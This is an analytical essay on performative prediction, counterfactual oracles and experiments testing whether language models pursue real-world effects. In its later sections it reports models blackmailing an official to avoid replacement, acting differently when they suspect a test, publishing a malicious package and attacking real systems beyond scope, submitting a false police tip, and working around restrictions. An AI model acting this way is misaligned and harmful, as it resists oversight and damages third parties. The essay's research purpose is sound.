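*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

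A *fixed point* is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. For the lamps, this means p = 3p² − 2p³, so p is 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Stated chance | True chance after shoppers read it | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.176 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.176 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The expected error is 4p²(1 − p)², which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is 0.5. An assistant that chooses p for accuracy, taking into account the effects of stating it, will therefore state 0 or 1. If it states 0, nobody buys a lamp. If it states 1, all three shoppers try to buy a lamp, and one of them goes home without one. The assistant is indifferent between selling both lamps and selling neither, but it prefers either to a day with an uncertain outcome, and it can bring about a predictable day without stating a false number.

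The steering wouldn't show up in the shop's records, because every forecast would come true. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, point out that self-fulfilling prophecies produce no error signal for this reason. In one of their examples, software predicts high crime in a neighbourhood. The police send extra patrols and so record more crime than they otherwise would have, which makes the prediction look correct. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives a mathematical version, in which predictors shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

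### Exaggerating for accuracy

The best forecasts for the lamps happen to be true. In other cases, a forecaster can improve its score by stating something slightly false. To adapt an example from Perdomo and colleagues, suppose the true chance is 0.7 plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is about 0.722, with an expected squared error of 0.2006. If the assistant states 0.75 instead, the true chance rises to 0.725 and the error falls to 0.2000. The forecast is now slightly too high, but it makes the sales slightly more certain, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

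*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under fairly mild conditions on how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it is at an extreme. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected squared error of 0.09. An AI whose only goal is to forecast accurately would instead forecast a run with certainty, because that raises the true chance of a run to 0.946 and lowers the expected error to 0.054.

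Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as we like. But these rules must penalize errors near some probabilities exponentially more than errors near others, and the forecaster may still prefer one fixed point to another. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate forecasts.

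Sometimes no single forecast can be correct. Suppose the manager orders more lamps whenever the stated chance of a sell-out is at least 50 percent. The true chance is 10 percent with the extra lamps and 90 percent without them, so her response makes any stated chance wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) recommends conditional forecasts for such cases. The forecast "10 percent if she orders more, 90 percent if she doesn't" is correct whatever the manager does after reading it.

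### Guessing text that already exists

Language models begin their training with a different task, which Byrnes calls *postdiction* in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*. Postdiction means guessing something that has already happened. When GPT-3, an early language model, learned to guess the next word of a document, somebody had probably written that word years before. In the shop, the equivalent is guessing from old records whether the lamps sold out on some day last year. The answer is fixed before the network guesses, so the network can lower its loss only by changing its guess. Training therefore gives it no incentive to manipulate anybody.

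Byrnes adds that we can get useful predictions this way without training on predictions. A network that keeps correcting its errors on existing data gradually learns patterns that also hold for future data.

The protection weakens if the model's outputs influence its later training data. Suppose the shop displays the assistant's forecast each month, then retrains the assistant on that month's sales. If the first forecast is 0.6, the lamps sell out 64.8 percent of the time that month, so the next forecast is about 0.65, followed by 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97. A first forecast of 0.4 would instead lead to forecasts that fall towards 0.

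The shop ends up at an extreme either way, as it would with an assistant that chose p for its accuracy. But each step of the retraining takes last month's sales as given and fits them, without comparing forecasts by their effects. The difference shows in the bank run, where a forecaster that starts at 0.5 and retrains this way drifts down to 0.1, although a forecast of 1 would score better. Oesterheld and colleagues think such procedures could be safer, because the final forecast depends on where the forecaster started and doesn't serve any goal. That forecast could still be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where methods of this kind settle on the forecasts with the highest expected error, once we count their effects.

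Byrnes gives a similar example with share prices. People secretly watch a model's predictions, buy shares when it predicts a rise, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Their purchases push prices up, so the predicted rises tend to happen, while the predicted falls often don't. The model gradually stops predicting falls. One remedy is to tell the model that people have seen its predictions, so that it can learn why the prices rose. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) finds the same feedback in current language-model systems that help to produce their own training data.

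A model could also produce manipulative predictions through a mistake in reasoning. Suppose the assistant has to complete the sentence "Today's bestseller will be the …", and the shop then gives it reviews of whichever item it names, for it to guess word by word. The assistant thinks the answer is the lamp with 60 percent probability and the kettle with 40 percent. Lamp reviews ramble, so even the likeliest one has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Kettle reviews are all much alike, and the likeliest has a probability of 1 in 50. If the assistant looks for the single likeliest way for the whole text to continue, it compares

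lamp: 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006

kettle: 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008

and answers "kettle", because that answer leads to reviews it can guess. This is an error, since the fact that lamp reviews are hard to guess is no evidence against the lamp. If we add up the probabilities of all the possible lamp reviews, the lamp gets its 60 percent back. A program that samples one token at a time from well-calibrated probabilities wouldn't make this mistake, but a model that judges whole scenarios by how plausible they feel might.

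Byrnes once thought this kind of error very important, because he was hoping for an ironclad guarantee against incentives to manipulate. He later saw it as one of many reasoning errors that a learning system would gradually correct. The later view seems reasonable for a system that keeps getting feedback, but less reassuring for one that people rely on before it has finished learning.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

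Postdiction works for old records, but the shop needs a forecast of tomorrow's sales. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. In the shop, the runtime would pick one day in a hundred at random and hide that day's forecast. A program would later score the hidden forecast against the actual sales. On the other 99 days, the runtime would give the assistant a score of zero and shut it down before displaying the forecast.

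Suppose the lamps sell out on 30 percent of days with no forecast on display. The assistant's expected penalty is then

0.01 × [(p − 0.3)² + 0.3 × 0.7]

The expected loss is lowest at p = 0.3, whatever the shoppers would do after reading the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a causal graph with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The answer still affects the first world, but the score depends only on the second, so there is no longer an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

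The drawback is that the forecast is wrong on most of the days when people use it. If the shop displays 0.3, fewer shoppers buy and the true chance falls to 0.216. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same problem when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if nobody saw the prediction, and 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the prediction if people did. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody read, but not for the others. For example, if a company would have earned 6 without a published prediction and the network predicted 6, the company earned 7.8 once people saw it. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true, but training did not reward the network for making it.

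*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. An oracle that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer can warn us about problems we could fix, while one that aims to be right after we read its answer has a reason to leave them out.

The design also limits which questions we can ask. A program has to score the hidden answers, so if we ask whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment even when the answer is hidden. The shop also mustn't react to a hidden forecast by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict what will happen after people read the second one's answer, which brings the problem back. And Byrnes worries that a supposedly hidden answer might still affect the world through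 a channel nobody thought of.

### Knowing the effects without choosing by them

A counterfactual oracle avoids steering by answering a question about a world without its answer. Bengio and colleagues want a predictor that can also answer questions about the world *with* its answer, and still not steer. The shop could ask such a predictor how likely the lamps are to sell out if the shop displays 0.7. If Q stands for the predictor's answer,

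Q(sell-out | do(display 0.7)) = 0.784

The do-operator matters here because a forecast that the shop sets by hand, like the refund command in the log, is not evidence of what came before it. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the predictor to treat released predictions as interventions, which can change its beliefs about the future but not about the past.

Other software, called the scaffold, decides what to display. It looks for a fixed point and, if there are several, chooses one using explicit criteria that people have audited, such as a lower predicted chance of harm. If there is no fixed point, it can choose the forecast closest to being one. Somebody still has to decide whether the shop displays 0, 0.5 or 1, and this decision affects whether the lamps sell. The design moves the decision out of the network and into code that people can read.

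The predictor's training has to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that nothing in it may favour one version of the predictor over another because of what releasing its answers would cause. This rules out the obvious kinds of reinforcement learning, and also some ways of choosing between saved versions. The shop may choose the version that better fits last year's records, but not the one whose forecasts came true more often after shoppers read them. It can use later sales only as ordinary records for training a new version. If those records include which forecast was on display, the new version can learn how forecasts affect sales, whereas the shop's monthly retraining only drifted towards an extreme.

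Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition, based on swapping possible futures. If two futures are equally likely before training and share the same past, swapping them throughout should make no difference to how training proceeds. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. A predictor that passes the swap test can't push the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. But it could push the number towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged.

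The shop example has the same gap. Swapping "the lamps sell out" with "the lamps don't sell out" turns a forecast of 1 into a forecast of 0, which rules out a preference for selling lamps but not a preference for extreme forecasts, since 0 and 1 are both extreme. The plainer requirement, that no signal about the effects of released forecasts reaches training, does rule out a preference for extremes. Bengio and colleagues say that exactly how the two requirements relate still needs study.

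The forecasters in this section show that a system can know about the effects of its predictions without those effects being its reasons for making them. The objection at the start of this report relied on inferring reasons from effects, and adding that the system knows about the effects doesn't make that inference valid.

| Forecaster | What it states | Knows how shoppers will react? | Does their reaction help to select the forecast? |
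|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses p for accuracy, effects included | 0 or 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle | 0.3 | Perhaps | No |
| Predictor that answers "what if we display p?" | The true chance for any p | Yes | No, the scaffold selects it |

The first and third forecasters could have identical knowledge of the shoppers, but one uses the curve to pick a number and the other just reports the curve. So a system can know in detail what effects its output will have while those effects play no part in why it produces that output.

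The forecast goal therefore gives the assistant a reason to influence the shoppers, as the refund goal does, if the forecast can change the sales it is scored against. Otherwise, it is as harmless to them as the reply goal.

### What if the goal comes from inside?

A rule about training signals doesn't guarantee what training will produce. Bengio and colleagues try to bound the risk with a theorem about *dangerous* predictors. These are predictors that would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all, even behind a guardrail that withholds answers it expects to be risky. The theorem states that

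P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

We sort possible predictors into bands of predictors with about the same training loss. R is the largest fraction of any band that is dangerous before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any band. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. This limit holds within every band, so it also holds on average across them.

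The argument therefore depends almost entirely on showing that C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either of them in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each. If the guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 turns, and one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, the fraction that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They argue that C is small because nothing in consequence-invariant training steers it towards the dangerous predictors.

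The tiny number depends on the mistakes being independent, which the authors say is an assumption made only for illustration. A neural network uses the same weights for every question, so a single false belief about which conversations are harmful could produce thousands of the mistakes together. They accept in the appendix that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors happen to lie in directions that barely affect the loss. The argument also assumes that a perfectly honest predictor behind the guardrail would be safe enough, and that nobody has slanted the training data. It doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and it isn't meant for harms that need only one bad answer, which could include a bank run started by a forecast.

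One objection is that a goal might arise without anybody rewarding it. Training selects for networks that predict well, and one of these might contain an *inner optimiser*, a search process with its own goal. Such a network could predict accurately almost all the time but give misleading answers when they would serve that goal.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound doesn't depend on where the errors come from. To cause the harm, an inner optimiser would have to make the guardrail underestimate danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way. They expect this pattern to be rare among predictors with the same loss, whether an inner goal or plain inaccuracy produces it. At the lowest possible loss it can't occur, because the predictor gives exactly the probabilities that its prior assumptions and the data support. They add that the system has to explain many of its answers through written statements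 that the predictor also evaluates, which would make a hidden plan harder to sustain. They accept, however, that a network could hold beliefs it never puts into words.

This reply is a good answer to the idea that consequence-invariant training would push a predictor towards an inner goal, but a weaker one to the possibility that inner goals are common among accurate predictors. Random networks almost never predict well, so the rarity of inner goals among them is little evidence about the few that do. If a network that models the world well already has most of what it needs to plan, then R could be large in the low-loss bands where training ends up. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing this by training many predictors to similar losses and searching for dangerous ones, but leave the tests to future work. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove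 it.

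## What do current language models show about how they treat their own outputs?

Researchers can study whether a language model chooses one word because of another word it will write later. This behavior is simpler than a hidden goal, and studying it doesn't require training hundreds of predictors.

### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although the model produces one token at a time, the researchers found signs of "rabbit" inside the network before the second line began, rather than only when the model reached the rhyme.

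The researchers looked for *features*, patterns of activity in the network that tend to accompany a particular word or idea. Features for "rabbit" and for another candidate, "habit", were active on the line break between the two lines. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the second line to lead up to "habit". When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70 percent of the time.

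Researchers studying Haiku found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or their method missed some of the features. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and describes planning circuits similar to Haiku's. It also cites experiments in which researchers nudge a model towards a wrong answer and the model writes an explanation that leads to that answer. The model must have represented the answer, in some sense, before it wrote the explanation.

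This is good evidence that a model can aim at a later string. A representation of "rabbit" helps cause the words that lead up to it, which is roughly what Fodor required of a goal. But the target is a word in the same output, and the experiment didn't vary what would happen after someone received the poem. In the shop, a feature for "approved" could be active before the assistant starts its sentence, whether its goal is only to write the word or to get a customer paid by writing it.

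### Real, or only a test?

To find out whether effects matter to a model, we need cases where it writes similar strings under different beliefs about what they will do. In a 2025 study of *agentic misalignment*, Anthropic put models from several developers to work in invented companies with harmless business goals. Each company then planned to replace the model, or changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal. In at least some runs, models from every developer did things such as blackmailing an official. A blackmail message is only text, and it can't prevent a replacement unless a real person reads it.

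In one version of the experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to work out whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting. They then sorted the runs by what the model wrote in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it produces before it acts. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, they report blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where the model stated that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was a test.

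The model may have held back the message when it thought the message would do nothing. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs, and the same pattern can appear when the belief has no influence at all. Suppose half the runs happen to reason carefully and half hastily:

| Kind of run | States that it is a test | Blackmails, whatever it states |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 5% |
| Hasty | 10% | 55% |

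Among the runs whose output describes the situation as real, nine in ten are hasty, so the blackmail rate is 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 5, or 50 percent. Among the runs whose output describes it as a test, the rate is 10 percent. Yet changing the belief in a run would not change its chance of blackmail. The plan could also influence the stated belief, if the model is already heading for blackmail and describes the situation as real because the plan then makes more sense.

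A model that suspects a test may infer that somebody is watching for blackmail, as well as that its message has no real victim. Even if the suspicion does affect its behaviour, the model might refrain because of the observer rather than the lack of a victim.

The scenarios were also narrow. The researchers, quoted in Fortune (2025), said they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and noted that real deployments usually offer more options. Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward have stopped blackmailing in this evaluation, according to *Anthropic finds answer*, a report on the German technology news site heise. That could reflect better training, but it is hard to be sure. Haiku 4.5 so often wrote that it was in a test that Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real situations, according to the company's documentation for the model, quoted by Willison. Anthropic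 also expected the model to be aware of the test even when it didn't mention one.

### Changing the evidence

An experiment that assigned the belief would avoid the problem of careful and hasty runs. Anthropic had material for such experiments from real incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during *capture-the-flag* exercises, where a model has to find a secret piece of data on a practice network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described all of this as a simulation.

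Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September 2026, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and accepted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements alone. By then, its researchers had taken the records of three incidents, cut each one off near a harmful step, edited the evidence in it, and let the model continue from there many times.

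Researchers added signs that the internet was real just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of continuations that acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share that acted outside the practice network stayed at about 45 percent.

Mythos 5 sent much the same commands whether or not it acknowledged that they might affect real systems. I think it is at least as plausible that it treated them as actions with real effects as that it treated them as mere text, because the edits changed who might get hurt but left the package just as useful for finding the flag.

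If a model's world goal is to get the flag and it places no value on strangers' computers, it has the same reason to publish the package in either case. Harm to strangers is a side effect that plays no part in reaching that goal. Mythos 5 also spent most of the session trying different ways to get the package accepted, so the results of its commands clearly influenced what it wrote next.

The model did change its behaviour after a blunter edit, which added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet. No continuation then published the package by the original route, although 22 percent looked for a simulated way to do it. Clear information about a command's effects can therefore change whether the model sends it. The line may also have worked as an implied prohibition, since a practice exercise doesn't normally include the public internet.

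An internal research model had also attacked strangers' systems, but stopped after it noticed a real company's name. The researchers returned to that point and wrote the first sentence of the model's next reasoning. When they wrote that the situation was real, the model backed off in every continuation. It backed off in 14 percent of continuations when they wrote a neutral sentence, and in none when they wrote that the internet was simulated.

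This experiment comes closest to assigning a belief. Because the researchers chose which runs got which sentence, it avoids the problem that some runs are more careful than others. But writing a sentence into a model's reasoning isn't the same as giving it a belief. A system trained to continue text may back off because passages that begin "this is a real company" usually continue that way. The result shows that the sentence affects the action, but not whether concern for the company plays any part.

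Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. It usually acknowledged that the company was real, but also said it had permission. The researchers edited its record in three ways.

| What the researchers added | Continuations that acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
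| A banner stating that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The same command can be part of an agreed exercise or a break-in, depending on who authorised it. Similarly, the same two words approve a refund only while the assistant has authority. Opus 4.7 responded to information about authority but hardly at all to further evidence that the company was real. This is evidence against the model having a goal of merely emitting certain commands, unless prohibitions in the text can override that goal.

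These experiments have limits. The records already contained many of the model's own earlier steps, which may have encouraged it to carry on. In the longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the outside systems' responses, and language models graded most of the results. The researchers also used tools that translate a network's activity into words. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, these tools picked up a signal that the environment was real. But the tools' output can be fabricated, and Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive.

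*Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment that gave Anthropic's programming agent the same tasks under three sets of instructions. The first set described only the task, the second added that the code would become training data for a new model, and the third also said that no human would review it. On a task to speed up code for graphics chips, the added sentences raised the cost of a session by 42 to 62 percent. They also led to worse code in the initial experiment, but in a larger rerun the difference was smaller and statistically inconclusive. On a second task, repairing a planted bug, the average number of turns rose from 4.8 to 5.7, and every run found the same fix.

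Reading about how its code would be used therefore seems to have changed how the agent worked, with no clear change in what it produced. It may have spent the extra turns checking its work, though the experiment can't confirm this. The last set of instructions also made two changes at once, giving the code a different use and removing the reviewer.

### Strings that reached real websites

Some model outputs have had real effects during what was meant only as a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access while testing its hacking skills. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

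On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model was working through an automated exercise in which it invented example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then performed them. One page was about the murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. The instructions prohibited purchases, new accounts and several other things, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description. It asked the police to get in touch, left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form.

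The police later found the tip in the website's records. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic didn't discover the submission until 28 September, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

If the model had only displayed the same sentences in a chat window, they would have been a tasteless but harmless example of a tip. Submitting the form made them a false statement to the police. Anthropic's reading is that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though the company says its view may change. On that reading, the model resembles the assistant with the reply goal that promises a refund the shop doesn't owe. The empty contact fields meant the police couldn't have replied, but they are weak evidence for this reading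 because the instructions told the model not to enter personal data. One run can't settle whether the model represented the form as leading to real detectives.

The tip is one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic judges that the known cases had minimal real-world impact and describes most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given. In one case, while helping a researcher with a statistics project, Mythos 5 obtained data from a state agency without paying the required fee.

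Persistence looks more like the refund goal than the reply goal, because the model tries something else when its first output doesn't get the result. But the failure reaches the model as text, such as an error message, and training may have taught it to respond to that text by issuing another command. To learn which result the model was pursuing, we would need to change what the commands do.

### An experiment that could tell

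Suppose the shop has trained its assistant to handle refund claims with the command `blue()`, which has always paid the customer. We can't tell from this training whether the assistant aims to issue the command or to pay the customer. An engineer adds a second command, `green()`, and tells the assistant what each command currently does. Crossing the two commands with their possible effects gives four conditions.

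| What `blue()` does | What `green()` does | If the assistant aims at emitting `blue()` | If the assistant has the refund goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Nothing | `blue()` | `blue()` |
| Nothing | Pays | `blue()` | `green()` |
| Pays | Pays | `blue()` | Either |
| Nothing | Nothing | `blue()` | Looks for another way |

The commands are worded the same in the first and last rows, and only what `blue()` does changes, so comparing these rows repeats the rewiring test. In the third row, both commands have the same effect, so a consistent preference for one must come from the wording or from habit.

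An assistant might also care about both. Let w be the value it places on writing `blue()`, and v the value it places on the customer getting paid. In the second row, suppose `green()` pays with probability p. The assistant should then choose

`blue()` if w > p × v, and `green()` if w < p × v

The engineer can lower p from one run to the next until the assistant switches back to `blue()`. If it switches at p = 0.2, then w is a fifth of v, so the assistant would give up a 20 percent chance of payment to keep its usual wording. This assumes the assistant believes the stated chances and weighs them roughly as expected utility requires.

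If the assistant switches from `blue()` to `green()` when the payment does, it isn't aiming at one fixed string. It might still be aiming to send whatever the parser currently accepts, or to do what the engineer's notice seems to recommend. To distinguish these from the refund goal, the engineer could announce that the parser still accepts `green()` but the bank is rejecting its payments, and that a message to an employee will get the customer paid. An assistant that aims only at acceptance would still send `green()`. An assistant with the refund goal would write to the employee, but so would one that does what notices recommend, so the engineer should also try notices that state the facts without hinting at what to do.

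If the assistant keeps sending `blue()`, it may have a text goal, or it may have ignored the notice. Asking it what `blue()` does is a weak check, because Mythos 5 could acknowledge that its target might be real and still act the same way. The engineer could also ask the assistant to tell a new employee which command to use. If it correctly recommends `green()` but keeps sending `blue()` itself, it can evidently use the information, which makes a text goal or a strong habit more likely.

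The notice that tells the assistant about a new effect also changes the text it reads. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that seemingly superficial changes to prompts and formats can alter a model's behaviour even when the task means the same thing. The engineer should therefore use many different names for the commands, swap their roles in half the runs, and word the notice in several ways. The notice's position also matters. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40 percent if it came three turns earlier. Placing the notice closer to the decision in one condition than in another could therefore produce a difference unrelated to payments.

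The assistant might also suspect that the shop is a test and that neither command pays anybody. If it then switches to `green()`, it may be playing the part of an assistant that wants customers paid. Running the experiment on real claims for small sums would make the notices true, but the assistant might still not believe them.

The engineer could also change the commands so that both pay the customer but `blue()` takes the money from another customer's account. An assistant that switches to `green()` is responding to an effect that neither the refund goal nor the goal of writing `blue()` covers. If it keeps sending `blue()`, the other customer's loss didn't outweigh its habit or its aim, but we still can't tell whether its goal was to issue the refund or only to write `blue()`.
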